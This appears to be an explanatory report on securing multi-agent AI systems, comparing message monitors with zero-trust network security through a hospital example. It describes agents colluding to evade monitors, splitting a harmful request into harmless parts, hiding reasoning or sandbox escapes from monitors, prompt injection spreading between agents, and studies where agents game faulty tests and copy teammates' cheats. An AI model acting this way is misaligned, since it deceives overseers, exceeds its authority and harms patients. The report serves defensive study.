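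*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) mathematically defines a monitor that can restrict a single agent as a precaution. The monitor allows or denies each request and each reading of untrusted material, and updates its own state after every step. For instance, it can withdraw a tool once the agent has read something untrusted. In a group, that state would have to follow the information to the next agent. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could ask another agent that still has the tool to use it.

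### Rewriting every message

A paraphraser rewrites a message in different words while keeping its meaning, without first deciding whether anything is wrong. This is meant to destroy anything that depends on the exact wording, such as a code hidden in the choice of synonyms or an attack that works only with a particular string of characters. It does not remove harm in the meaning itself, so a faithful paraphrase of Ms Lopez's diagnosis still discloses it. A poor paraphrase may also lose detail, for example by turning "within a fortnight" into "soon".

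Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method in *ORBIT*, a framework for testing attacks and defences in groups of agents. A separate model summarised the output of tools before the working agents saw it. On a test where several agents fix faults in the same software, the share of faults fixed was 9.2 percentage points lower with the summaries, whether or not there was an attack. When one agent was secretly inserting security holes, that agent's success rate fell from 72% to 48%, a drop that Hagag and colleagues do not mark as statistically significant. Rewriting messages may lose less information than summarising tool output, but exact details matter in both.

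### Harmless parts of a harmful plan

Someone who wants the home addresses of the hospital's diabetic patients could split the task across three messages. The first is a request to the records worker for a list of patients who attended the diabetes clinic this year, to help plan clinic capacity. The second, an hour later, is a request for the addresses of patients on a numbered list, so that the hospital can post letters. The third is a request to the booking worker to join two files. Each request is routine, so a monitor that judges each message alone has no reason to stop any of them, even though together they reveal where the diabetic patients live.

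Hagag and colleagues tested a monitor that judged each action separately in the same software task. It cut the success rate of attacks by one compromised agent from 72% to 12%. When two agents worked together, their attacks succeeded 30% of the time with or without the monitor. The researchers explain that each colluding agent's actions can look harmless on their own.

The monitor also blocked at least one legitimate action in 28% of harmless tasks. The agents generally recovered by trying again, so they finished about as much work as before. Raising the threshold for blocking removed these false alarms but let the single compromised agent succeed 30% of the time.

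Reading the whole conversation should help. The monitor can see that "the list" is a list of diabetic patients, that the stated reasons don't fit together, or that the clerk asked for none of this. It can also combine weak evidence from several messages. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026), a study of private information leaking through agents' messages, one detector had an AUROC of 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on sixteen messages together. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But in another variant of the leak, the same detector scored only 0.540 even with sixteen messages.

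Giving a monitor more history doesn't guarantee that it will stop collusion. Hagag and colleagues also tested a guardian, a monitor that keeps a history instead of judging each action afresh, and the colluding pair succeeded 34% of the time against it. The pair's success rate with no defence is uncertain, ranging from about 19% to 44%, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. They also describe using GPT-5 Nano, a small model, to watch a much stronger one. A stronger monitor that sees every agent's messages might do better, but their experiment doesn't show that it would.

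A monitor that reads a long history can more easily miss the relevant sentence, and it also reads more text from an attacker who may be trying to persuade it. Pramod and colleagues suggest reading only the coordinator's record, which would keep the history shorter.

### Reading the reasoning as well

Many models write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that precedes an answer or an action. Other agents normally don't receive it, so message inspection misses it unless the monitor has separate access. For example, the booking worker might reason that it can cancel another patient's appointment to free the 9:20 slot because nobody will check, then send the coordinator an ordinary confirmation that gives no hint of this.

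Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers should check agents' reasoning for an intention to misbehave, though they call this method fragile and say it will miss some misbehaviour. Reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent sends a message or acts, and can help an investigator tell a mistake from sabotage. But each agent's reasoning covers only its own part of the job, so a plan divided among several agents can still be hard to detect.

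A more basic difference is that a message has to contain whatever the recipient needs. However capable the coordinator becomes, it must still tell the booking worker which patient to book and where. A model doesn't need a visible chain of thought, though, if it can work out the answer without writing the steps down.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that monitors rely on are weakening. A Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), describes the tests. One recent model could solve, without writing out its working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student several times as long as the hardest ones earlier models could solve that way. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers asked them to, though they struggled to keep this up over very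 long texts. AISI has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that are better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without writing down the steps. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, can increase its control over the reasoning it writes down, as can training on text from other models. OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but it expects monitoring to get harder as models become more capable.

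Boundary monitoring can miss misbehaviour too. AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, recent models that tried to escape did so unnoticed more often than earlier models. The monitor still caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps, and AISI considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

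Messages between agents may stay readable for longer than reasoning does, because the recipient has to understand them. But the recipient is a model, so the messages could still become unreadable to people. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) include this drift among the failures they consider in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. Detectors that read activations, the numbers inside a model while it computes, don't depend on legible text.

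### Can the agents inspect one another?

The agents already read each other's messages, so they could also inspect them. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works when nobody is attacking and every agent is working toward the task's success.

In Srinivasan and colleagues' main experiment, a manager agent and eight programmer agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so they had to choose a balance. The researchers compared the teams with a single agent using the same model and ran each arrangement about 30 times.

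The teams generally chose a less safe balance. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. With Opus 4.7 it was 36 points lower, and with Sonnet 4.6 only about 1 point. On a second task, a program to recommend news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, so more capable models did not always have larger gaps.

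A group chat for all nine agents helped somewhat with two of the models but wasn't reliable. Srinivasan and colleagues also tried review by separate reviewers, by fellow programmers and by the manager, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap, and telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't either.

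The transcripts suggest a reason for the gap. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the work. They were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem if they did discover it. Together, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, which supports the explanation that responsibility was spread too thinly. That explanation fitted the news task less well.

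Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more than the chat or the reviews, but its effect was uneven on two of the five models. The most reliable arrangement was to have both a safety lead and a safety specification that the manager wrote before dividing the work. This combination brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent on all five models. It did nearly as well on the news task, except with Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

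Mutual inspection has another weakness when all the agents run on similar models. Reid and colleagues warn that such agents can share blind spots and tend to reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. Srinivasan and colleagues built each team from a single Anthropic model, so their results don't show whether agents running on different models would review each other better.

For the hospital, the study favours making one agent the safety lead and giving it the clerk's full request, a written list of what must never happen and the power to stop a booking. That would guard against neglect, but not against an attacker who took over the safety lead, which would have more authority than any other agent in the group.

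## What computer networks learned about trusting the inside

A group of agents that trusts its own members resembles an older kind of computer network. Organisations used to guard the boundary between their own machines and the internet, and largely trusted whatever was inside. Intruders who crossed the boundary found little to stop them, and security engineers responded with zero trust. Its main requirement is to check, for every request, who is making it and whether they are allowed to. This is narrower than requiring someone to read everything inside the network.

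### The guarded edge

The usual guard is a firewall, a device or program that allows or blocks connections according to set rules. Suppose the hospital keeps its reception computers, patient records and payroll on one network behind a firewall. The firewall blocks a stranger on the internet who tries to connect to the records database, but it doesn't block a reception computer that tries the same thing, because it examines only traffic that crosses the network's edge.

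*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares this arrangement to an airport. Passengers pass through one checkpoint and then mingle with crew and staff near the gates, where everyone is considered trusted. The checkpoint can't enforce rules beyond its own location.

Perimeter security made sense when organisations had only fairly rigid tools, because guarding a few choke points covered the most traffic for the least effort. Then staff began to work from home, bring their own phones and use software that ran on other companies' machines. The network no longer had a single edge to guard, so the design would have needed rethinking even without any break-ins. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a security industry group, was arguing against trusting a machine because of its location. John Kindervag, then at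 the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust".

### From the first machine to the next

ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, defines lateral movement as the techniques that adversaries use to enter and control remote systems on a network. Intruders usually need these techniques because the first machine they break into rarely holds anything valuable.

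At the hospital, a receptionist might open a malicious attachment and give an intruder control of one reception computer. The intruder searches that computer for saved passwords and looks for other machines on the network. Perhaps a technician once logged in to fix the printer and left a password behind. The intruder uses it to log in to a server, with the same remote-access tool the technician uses, and searches there for the next password. After a few such steps, the intruder may reach the patient records without breaking through any defenses after the first machine.

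MITRE notes that intruders can be harder to detect when they use legitimate passwords and built-in tools instead of their own software. Its catalogue also includes methods that exploit trust between colleagues. An intruder who controls one employee's email account can send files to others, who are more likely to open them because they come from a colleague. An intruder can also add malicious code to a file on a shared drive and wait for someone to open it.

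Stolen passwords and excessive permissions now play a part in most of the intrusions that security firms investigate. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), 82% of the firm's detections in 2025 involved no malicious software. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) found that weaknesses in identity, such as stolen logins, played a material role in almost 90% of investigations. The firm also examined more than 680,000 identities in cloud systems and found that 99% had excessive permissions. A filter that looks only for malicious software would detect little in an intrusion that consists of ordinary logins.

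### How long intruders stay and how fast they move

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives the median time that intruders went undetected in 2025 as 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had got jobs as remote IT workers.

| Interval, for intrusions in 2025 | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First access to a second machine, criminal groups, average | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
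| First access to data theft, fastest quarter of cases | 72 minutes | Palo Alto Networks |
| First access to data theft, median | 2 days | Palo Alto Networks |
| First access to detection, median | 14 days | Mandiant |
| First access to detection, espionage, median | 122 days | Mandiant |

These figures come from different firms' cases, so one can't be subtracted from another, but the gap between two days and fourteen is wide enough to suggest that data has often been taken before anyone notices. Intruders are also getting faster. The 72-minute figure is down from 285 minutes in 2024, and the fastest move to a second machine that CrowdStrike recorded took 27 seconds. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and pass the access to others. Mandiant found that the median time for this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

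Victims often learn of an intrusion from someone else. An outside party told the organisation in 34% of Mandiant's cases, and the attackers did in another 14%.

All three firms sell security services, and they see a skewed sample. Palo Alto Networks says its cases had escalated until the client's own security staff called for help. Attempts that a firewall stopped don't appear in such data, so it shows what happens after a perimeter fails, not how often perimeters fail. The speeds are a reason not to rely on people to read alerts. If someone takes an hour to look into a warning, the average criminal intruder has already reached a second machine. A control that refuses the connection doesn't depend on how quickly someone responds.

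### One request under zero trust

Rose and colleagues assume that an attacker is already inside the network. They do not trust a machine just because of its location on the network or because the organisation owns it.

They set out seven tenets, which they treat as ideals that a given design may not fully meet:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. The organisation secures all communication, including communication inside its own network.
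3. It grants access to one resource for one session, with no more privilege than the task needs. Access to one resource never brings access to another.
4. The decision follows a policy that can take account of the user, the device, the time, past behaviour and other conditions.
5. The organisation monitors the state of its own devices, for instance whether they have the latest security fixes.
6. It checks identity and permission before allowing access, and keeps checking while the session lasts.
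7. It collects as much information as it can about devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve the policy.

Two components apply these ideas. The policy decision point decides whether to grant a request, and the policy enforcement point opens or blocks the connection. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out.

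Suppose a nurse on a hospital laptop wants to open the patient-records application. A small program on the laptop sends the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine checks what the nurse's role allows, whether the laptop has its security fixes and what the records application requires. It may also check reports of current attacks. If the engine approves the request, the administrator gives the laptop and a gateway in front of the application what they need to connect, such as a session key. The laptop and gateway then exchange encrypted data. The administrator closes the connection when the nurse finishes, the session times out or a security alert comes in.

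The policy engine decides before any patient data moves. It receives this nurse's request, made from this laptop at ten in the morning, to open the records application, but it doesn't need to read Maria Lopez's blood tests. Rose and colleagues keep the two kinds of traffic logically separate, with requests and decisions on a control plane and the work itself on a data plane.

The arrangement also has weaknesses. If the policy engine or administrator stops working, nobody can open a new connection, and the hospital may stop working too. An attacker who takes over the administrator can let anyone in. Rose and colleagues also expect the system to wrongly refuse some requests during a period of tuning.

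Under zero trust, an intruder with a personnel officer's stolen password and laptop may still be able to open the personnel database, because the officer can. But the intruder should not be able to go on to payroll or patient records, which the officer has no permission to use.

### Smaller compartments

Segmentation divides a network into parts and controls what passes between them. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), distinguishes two scales. Macrosegmentation creates a few large compartments for broad purposes, such as one for software in development and one for systems in use. Microsegmentation creates many small ones around particular applications or data.

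In CISA's example of a data centre, a traditional design might put all the servers in one segment, which any compromised computer in the organisation could potentially reach. A design with smaller segments lets each server communicate only with the servers it needs. In the hospital, the records database would accept connections only from the records application. An intruder on the reception computer could not reach the database, even with its password.

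The borders don't have to follow the physical wiring. An organisation can enforce them in network equipment, in software on each machine or in the platform that runs its cloud services. Network equipment is familiar and often already installed, but it may reveal little about which user or application is behind a connection. Software on each machine has that information, but it may not run on older systems or specialised appliances. A hospital has many of these older systems and appliances, so it would probably need a mixture of methods.

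Microsegmentation is harder to manage than a few large compartments, and a wrong rule can cut off a service that people need. CISA therefore advises organisations to convert one application or group of systems at a time. They choose a candidate, identify its dependencies, select a policy and test it before enforcing it. The test can run in a permissive mode, which flags forbidden connections without blocking them. If the hospital's pharmacy system queries the records database every night, staff can see this in the log before they enforce a rule that would interrupt prescriptions.

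But the same problem remains inside each compartment on a smaller scale. Rose and colleagues note that a gateway in front of a group of systems may not protect each one. CISA tells designers to work out how an adversary could get around a segment's border, and to monitor that route if they can't close it.

### Checking a request without reading the reply

Segmentation and access checks both use facts about a connection: who is requesting access, from which device, to which resource and under what conditions. In CISA's version of the process, the system also records each decision. None of this, by itself, requires anyone to read the content of all traffic.

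In NIST's guidance on zero trust, Rose and colleagues want organisations to inspect and log their traffic or, where they cannot decrypt it, at least to log and inspect metadata such as source, destination and time. They accept that some traffic, possibly most of it, will be unreadable to the monitoring tools. Their own design adds to the difficulty by calling for encryption on every connection inside the network. Zero trust still works where reading the traffic isn't practical.

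Metadata can reveal unusual behavior. Rose and colleagues describe a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. If the same account requests more than 100, a policy engine that uses recent history can raise an alert from the count alone, without reading the records. An engine that evaluates each request in isolation may miss the change, since the officer has permission to open every record.

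A patient thief could take 25 records a day and stay within the normal range. Reading the database queries might not help much, because the thief's queries would look like the officer's. Reading outgoing traffic could reveal the theft if the thief uploads the records to an outside site in a recognisable form. Content inspection is therefore most useful where an authorised action precedes an unauthorised transfer.

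In a network, the request for access is usually separate from the content that follows, which makes it possible to judge one without the other. (Zero trust for AI agents has to cope with requests that are themselves free text.)

### The price of reading encrypted traffic

When a nurse's browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate, a digital document used to verify the site's identity and help set up encryption. Anyone who intercepts the traffic sees only scrambled data. To read it, the hospital has to put an inspection device in the middle of the connection.

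The device sends the browser its own certificate, which the hospital has configured its computers to accept. It decrypts what the browser sends, examines it, encrypts it again and passes it to the real website over a separate connection. It handles replies the same way. For traffic to the hospital's own website, the device can use that site's certificate and keys.

The browser no longer sees the real website's certificate, so it depends on the device to check it. It also depends on the device to use strong encryption for its own connection to the website. If the device does either badly, every connection that passes through it becomes less secure, and the nurse's browser may show nothing wrong.

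The device also gathers passwords, patient records and private messages in readable form in one place. Intruders already look for such places. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes espionage groups that take over routers and similar equipment and use the built-in recording functions to collect sensitive data and unencrypted passwords as they pass. These groups can gather intelligence without moving on to a workstation or a server. CrowdStrike found that 40% of the software flaws that China-linked groups exploited in 2025 were in equipment at the network's edge, such as firewalls and gateways, which organisations often monitor poorly. A device that decrypts everything would give the same intruders more readable data than a router does, though neither finding is specifically about inspection devices.

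Rose and colleagues warn that stored traffic and metadata become a target because attackers can use them to learn how the organisation works and where to look next. Access policies are also a target, since they list which accounts can open what. Rose and colleagues recommend the strictest access rules for both the stored data and the policies. They also tell organisations to assess the privacy risks of intercepting traffic, which may mean informing users or obtaining their consent.

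An organisation can reduce these drawbacks by decrypting selectively. The hospital might inspect only the traffic leaving the servers that hold patient records. The device would then cover an obvious route for stolen records without decrypting the staff's online banking.

### Equifax's blind inspection device

The 2017 breach at Equifax, one of the three largest US credit-reporting companies, involved a device that had stopped inspecting network traffic. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) described the breach in *Data Protection* (2018), a report to Congress. GAO relied on documents and interviews, largely from Equifax and its consultant, and did not verify the company's security controls itself.

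The attackers came in through an online portal where people could dispute entries in their credit files. Fortune (2018), summarising GAO's findings, traces the breach to a single web server with out-of-date software. The attackers then found a database of unencrypted login details and used them to open other internal databases. They ran about 9,000 queries and went unnoticed for 76 days. Between May and July 2017 they obtained personal information on at least 145.5 million people in the United States and nearly a million elsewhere.

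Equifax had a device to inspect network traffic for signs of an attack. The device needed a valid certificate to inspect encrypted traffic, and its certificate had expired. The device kept letting encrypted traffic through uninspected, and the attackers used encrypted connections to send commands and remove data.

Accounts differ slightly on how long this lasted. Fortune says staff took ten months to notice. The Shostack + Friends Blog quotes GAO as saying the certificate had expired about ten months before the breach. If the 76 days came after those ten months, the device had not been inspecting traffic for about a year.

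According to a GAO passage in BreachExchange's *Attackers Made 9,000 Unauthorized Database Queries in Equifax Hack*, an administrator found the fault during routine checks of the equipment. Equifax renewed the certificate, inspection resumed and the company discovered the intrusion. This is evidence for reading traffic, because the device helped reveal the intrusion almost as soon as it worked again.

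It is also evidence of how such devices fail. Because the traffic kept flowing, nothing prompted anyone to look. If the device had blocked whatever it couldn't inspect, the portal would probably have stopped working and someone would have found the expired certificate quickly. But many organisations would rather not have a missed renewal take a public service offline. A less disruptive remedy is an alarm for when the device stops inspecting anything. Mandiant similarly recommends an alert whenever logs end unexpectedly.

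Other controls could have exposed the attack even while the device could not read the traffic. The Shostack + Friends Blog asks whether the dispute database normally connected to those other databases and ran such queries. Encryption hides what a connection carries but not that the connection exists. A record of which machines contacted which databases, and how often, might have been enough to raise the alarm if somebody had compared it with normal activity.

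Segmentation would have helped sooner. Equifax's own investigation found that the segmentation of access to databases was one of four major factors in the breach, along with identification, detection and data governance. If the other databases had refused connections from the dispute portal's systems, the stolen logins would have been much less useful there. Because the logins were genuine, checking them alone would not have stopped the attackers, but also checking which machine they came from might have.

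The Equifax breach is therefore a stronger case for segmentation than for inspection. Segmentation could have kept the attackers away from most of the data whether or not anyone noticed them, while inspection could have shortened the theft only while the inspection device worked and someone responded to its warnings.

### Two more recent intrusions

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that gives intruders a hidden way back in. They install it on network equipment and on the platforms that run virtual machines. In the cases Mandiant investigated, it went undetected for an average of 393 days. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so in a case of average length they would find the intruder after losing the logs from the first 303 days, including the day of the break-in. Mandiant warns that an organisation without that evidence may have to assume the worst and tell its customers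 so. The clearest lesson is to keep logs for longer and to store them away from the machines they describe, because some intruders delete local logs.

BRICKSTORM is also a reason to read encrypted traffic. In one campaign that Palo Alto Networks tracked, the program hid its communication with the intruders inside ordinary encrypted web sessions, where network monitoring was much less likely to find it. Decrypting those sessions might have exposed it, unless the intruders had added another layer of encryption underneath. Yet Kutscher reports that intruders install the same program on network appliances that can't run the usual security tools. If an inspection device can't run them either, intruders could hide there too and have access to all the traffic it decrypts.

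Reading messages would probably have helped less in another case from Palo Alto Networks. Attackers compromised a service that companies had connected to Salesforce, which stores their customer data. They used the service's valid access tokens, which let one program use another without a password, and their activity looked like the routine automation that the connection was set up to perform. When one victim reviewed its account afterwards, it found nearly 100 other outside services connected to Salesforce. Many were dormant or unmonitored, or belonged to people who had left. Each still had the permissions it was once given, which the company could have withdrawn without reading any messages.

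## How a fault spreads from one agent to another

Agents act on what they read, and much of what they read comes from other agents. An attacker may therefore need only a persuasive instruction, a false claim or a bad example to get from one agent to the next, whereas an intruder in a computer network needs a password, an access token or malicious code to move between machines. False claims and bad examples can also spread without an attacker.

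### Instructions that agents pass on

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. If a laboratory's note in Maria Lopez's record contains a sentence addressed to AI agents, the records worker may obey it as though the hospital had written it. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) formally defines the attack as adding an instruction to material that an agent processes, with the result that the agent acts differently than it would have with the clean material and makes at least one tool call it had no authority to make.

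That last condition is awkward for a group of agents. If the records worker merely repeats the instruction to the coordinator, no injection has happened yet on Ge's definition, because the worker is allowed to write to the coordinator. The definition applies only when some later agent, perhaps the booking worker, does something forbidden.

An instruction spreads only if one agent accepts it and repeats it in something it writes, and the next reader accepts it too. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens through ordinary messages. In one set-up, six agents shared a programming job, and the researchers gave one of them a cause to promote, such as whale welfare or AI supremacy. In another, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation after each meeting, so only what they had saved in their files carried over to the next.

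Some ideas lasted through ten meetings in a row. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and agents with work to do often forgot to pass anything on. In the paired meetings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions stopped nearly all the spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. That seems fair, since they also found no evidence of very successful spread on Moltbook, a real social network for agents.

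Their results also include messages that kept spreading after losing their original content. One began as praise for American technology and, several meetings later, ended as advice about the operating system the agents ran on. A monitor that searched for the original wording would have missed the later versions.

A fault can spread between agents that never write to one another. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants that had private memories and no way to contact each other, but whose users exchanged ordinary documents. In the larger simulations, an instruction planted in one document reached 60% to 80% of the assistants that ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, through chains of up to eight. The main version of the attack relied on an outside service that restored the instruction's wording at each step. Without it, the instruction degraded as assistants summarised and paraphrased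 it. Strict limits on outgoing traffic would cut off that service, so a control at the boundary can weaken spread among the agents inside it.

### A contact list that did not exist

Reid and colleagues describe a false claim that spread without an attacker in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for it over four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The error spread without any agent exceeding its permissions, and using models from different companies didn't prevent it.

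Newer models may be harder to mislead. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a listening agent made ten to fifteen decisions based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so contradictions could expose the liar, but nobody told the listener to expect one. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The hospital's coordinator, however, has only one source for patient records, so if the records worker confuses two patients, there will be no second report to reveal the mistake.

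### Vaid's experiments on cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest study of bad examples. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, and fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Vaid counted each session of a model as one agent, and counted it again in each round. About 80% of the sessions used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

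Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade special treatment of the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test, while a cheating agent wrote code to produce the wrong answer needed to pass the test.

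When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round, with each piece marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

But a third of the agents in teams had already cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when their instructions included that sentence, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it. So an innocent description of how the checking works can start the habit, and a teammate's example then spreads it to nearly every agent.

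One accepted cheat in the record was usually enough to get agents to cheat, though the effect depended on the model. The share of GPT-5.6 Luna agents that cheated rose from 44% with no accepted cheat in the record to 96% with one. For GPT-4.1 it rose from 9% to 86%, but for GPT-5.6 Terra only from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

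In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in up to 85% of its submissions after seeing ten cheating examples, so Anthropic's models can't be assumed safe in general. GPT-5.5 almost never cheated after seeing such examples, but did so more often when it could see why its first attempt had failed and try again. Cheating also passed through shared memory and written plans, so inspecting only the code that agents exchange would leave those routes open.

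Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and no code was marked as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round afterwards to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid assigned only the first cheater, so this gap could partly reflect other things that neighbouring agents had in common. However, the smaller experiments, which controlled what each agent saw, gave results in the same direction. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none cheated.

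### Rejecting a cheat after others have seen it

Most agents still copied the cheat when it was marked as rejected. When the record included a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell only from 96% to 68%.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the team kept cheating. The other agents could still see the rejected code, and 59 of 172 cheated. Some of them might have cheated anyway, since a third of agents in the earlier team experiment cheated when the record was empty.

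Vaid suggests that agents copy an accepted cheat because it looks like permission and because it supplies working code for a test that no honest solution can pass. Rejecting the cheat removes the apparent permission, but other agents can still see the code.

When a monitor inspects messages, how soon it acts and what it does about a bad message therefore matter as much as the share of bad messages it catches. A monitor that reads the log an hour later and marks a bad message as rejected does little to protect the agents that have already read it. A monitor that withholds the message before delivery should do better, although Vaid did not test removing a rejected cheat from the record.

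Warnings worked best before the cheat was marked as accepted in the record. When the record didn't mark it as accepted or rejected, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, and to 2 after two warnings. Once the cheat was marked as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% of those who saw the same warning when the cheat was unmarked. This is mildly encouraging for Claude Code's auto mode, which attaches its warning to a subagent's results as the coordinator receives them.

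Detecting a cheat late is still useful, because the operator can replace the agents that saw it. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

### When inspection is enough to stop the spread

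In a simple model, each affected agent writes to *k* others, inspection stops a share *d* of those messages, and a message that gets through affects its recipient with probability *q*. Each affected agent then affects *kq*(1 − *d*) others on average. The number of newly affected agents grows with each generation if this average is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. To make the spread die out, inspection must therefore stop more than 1 − 1/(*kq*) of the messages.

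With *k* = 4 and *q* = 0.5, each agent would affect two others if nobody inspected anything, so *d* has to exceed 0.5. The last column below counts the first affected agent and the five generations after it.

| Share of messages stopped | Others affected by each agent | Total affected after five generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 63 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 16 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 6 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 3.7 |
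| 80% | 0.4 | 1.7 |

An imperfect monitor can therefore be well worth having, but the fault dies out only if each affected agent passes it to fewer than one other on average. The two judge models that Gosmar and Dahl tested had a recall of 43% and 84%. If they performed the same way here, the weaker one would leave each agent affecting 1.14 others, so the fault would keep spreading, but more slowly. The stronger one would cut that number to 0.32, and the fault would die out.

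Papadopoulos and colleagues reach the same threshold without inspection, finding that an idea tends to spread if each agent meets more than 1/*q* others. Hu and colleagues prove a related result for agents that learn from samples of earlier code. Good programmers slow the spread in this setting because their honest solutions leave fewer cheats in the samples. On hard problems, where honest solutions are scarce, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the threshold when the code included comments justifying the cheat, and cheating grew along the chain.

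Reading messages is only one way to get below 1. Limiting each agent to writing to two others instead of four has the same effect as stopping half the messages, and a warning in the agents' instructions lowers *q*.

An average *k* can mislead, though, because some agents write to many more agents than others do. In the hospital, the records worker writes only to the coordinator, but the coordinator writes to every worker. Inspecting the coordinator's outgoing messages should therefore stop more spread than inspecting any one worker's.

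Real groups are also finite, and their agents interact repeatedly. After three accepted cheats, every GPT-5.6 Luna agent in Vaid's experiment cheated, so *q* can rise as a fault becomes common. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which models agent failures as an epidemic, warns that repeated contacts and shared causes of failure can shift the threshold. Operators would have to estimate the threshold for their own system.

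### Monitors that repeat their mistakes

The model assumes that the monitor has an independent chance of catching each message. In practice, the copies may be nearly identical, and the same monitor reads them all. If it classifies the first copy as harmless, it will probably classify the next one the same way.

If a monitor stops 80% of bad messages on average and its misses are independent, the table shows 1.7 affected agents. A monitor that always detects four kinds of attack and never detects a fifth, equally common kind also has 80% recall. But while four in five attacks stop at the first agent, the other reaches 63, so the average is about 13 agents, nearly eight times as many.

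A second monitor may not fix this. Two independent monitors that each miss 20% would together miss only 4%, but two with the same blind spot would still miss 20%. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Those models weren't acting as monitors, but people use models like them as monitors. Anthropic saw similar uniformity in its own agents. When 30 of them began building a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name.

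Monitors can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same evidence. Hu and colleagues asked separate verifier agents to accept or reject code. Most verifiers accepted more cheats when they could see that the code had passed the flawed test. A second monitor is therefore more useful if it uses a different model and different evidence. For example, one monitor could read the message while the other checks the booking against the patient database.

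When copies of a bad message are similar, a defender who recognises one can find the others with a simple search, at least until the agents start rewriting the message.

### What zero trust does for agents

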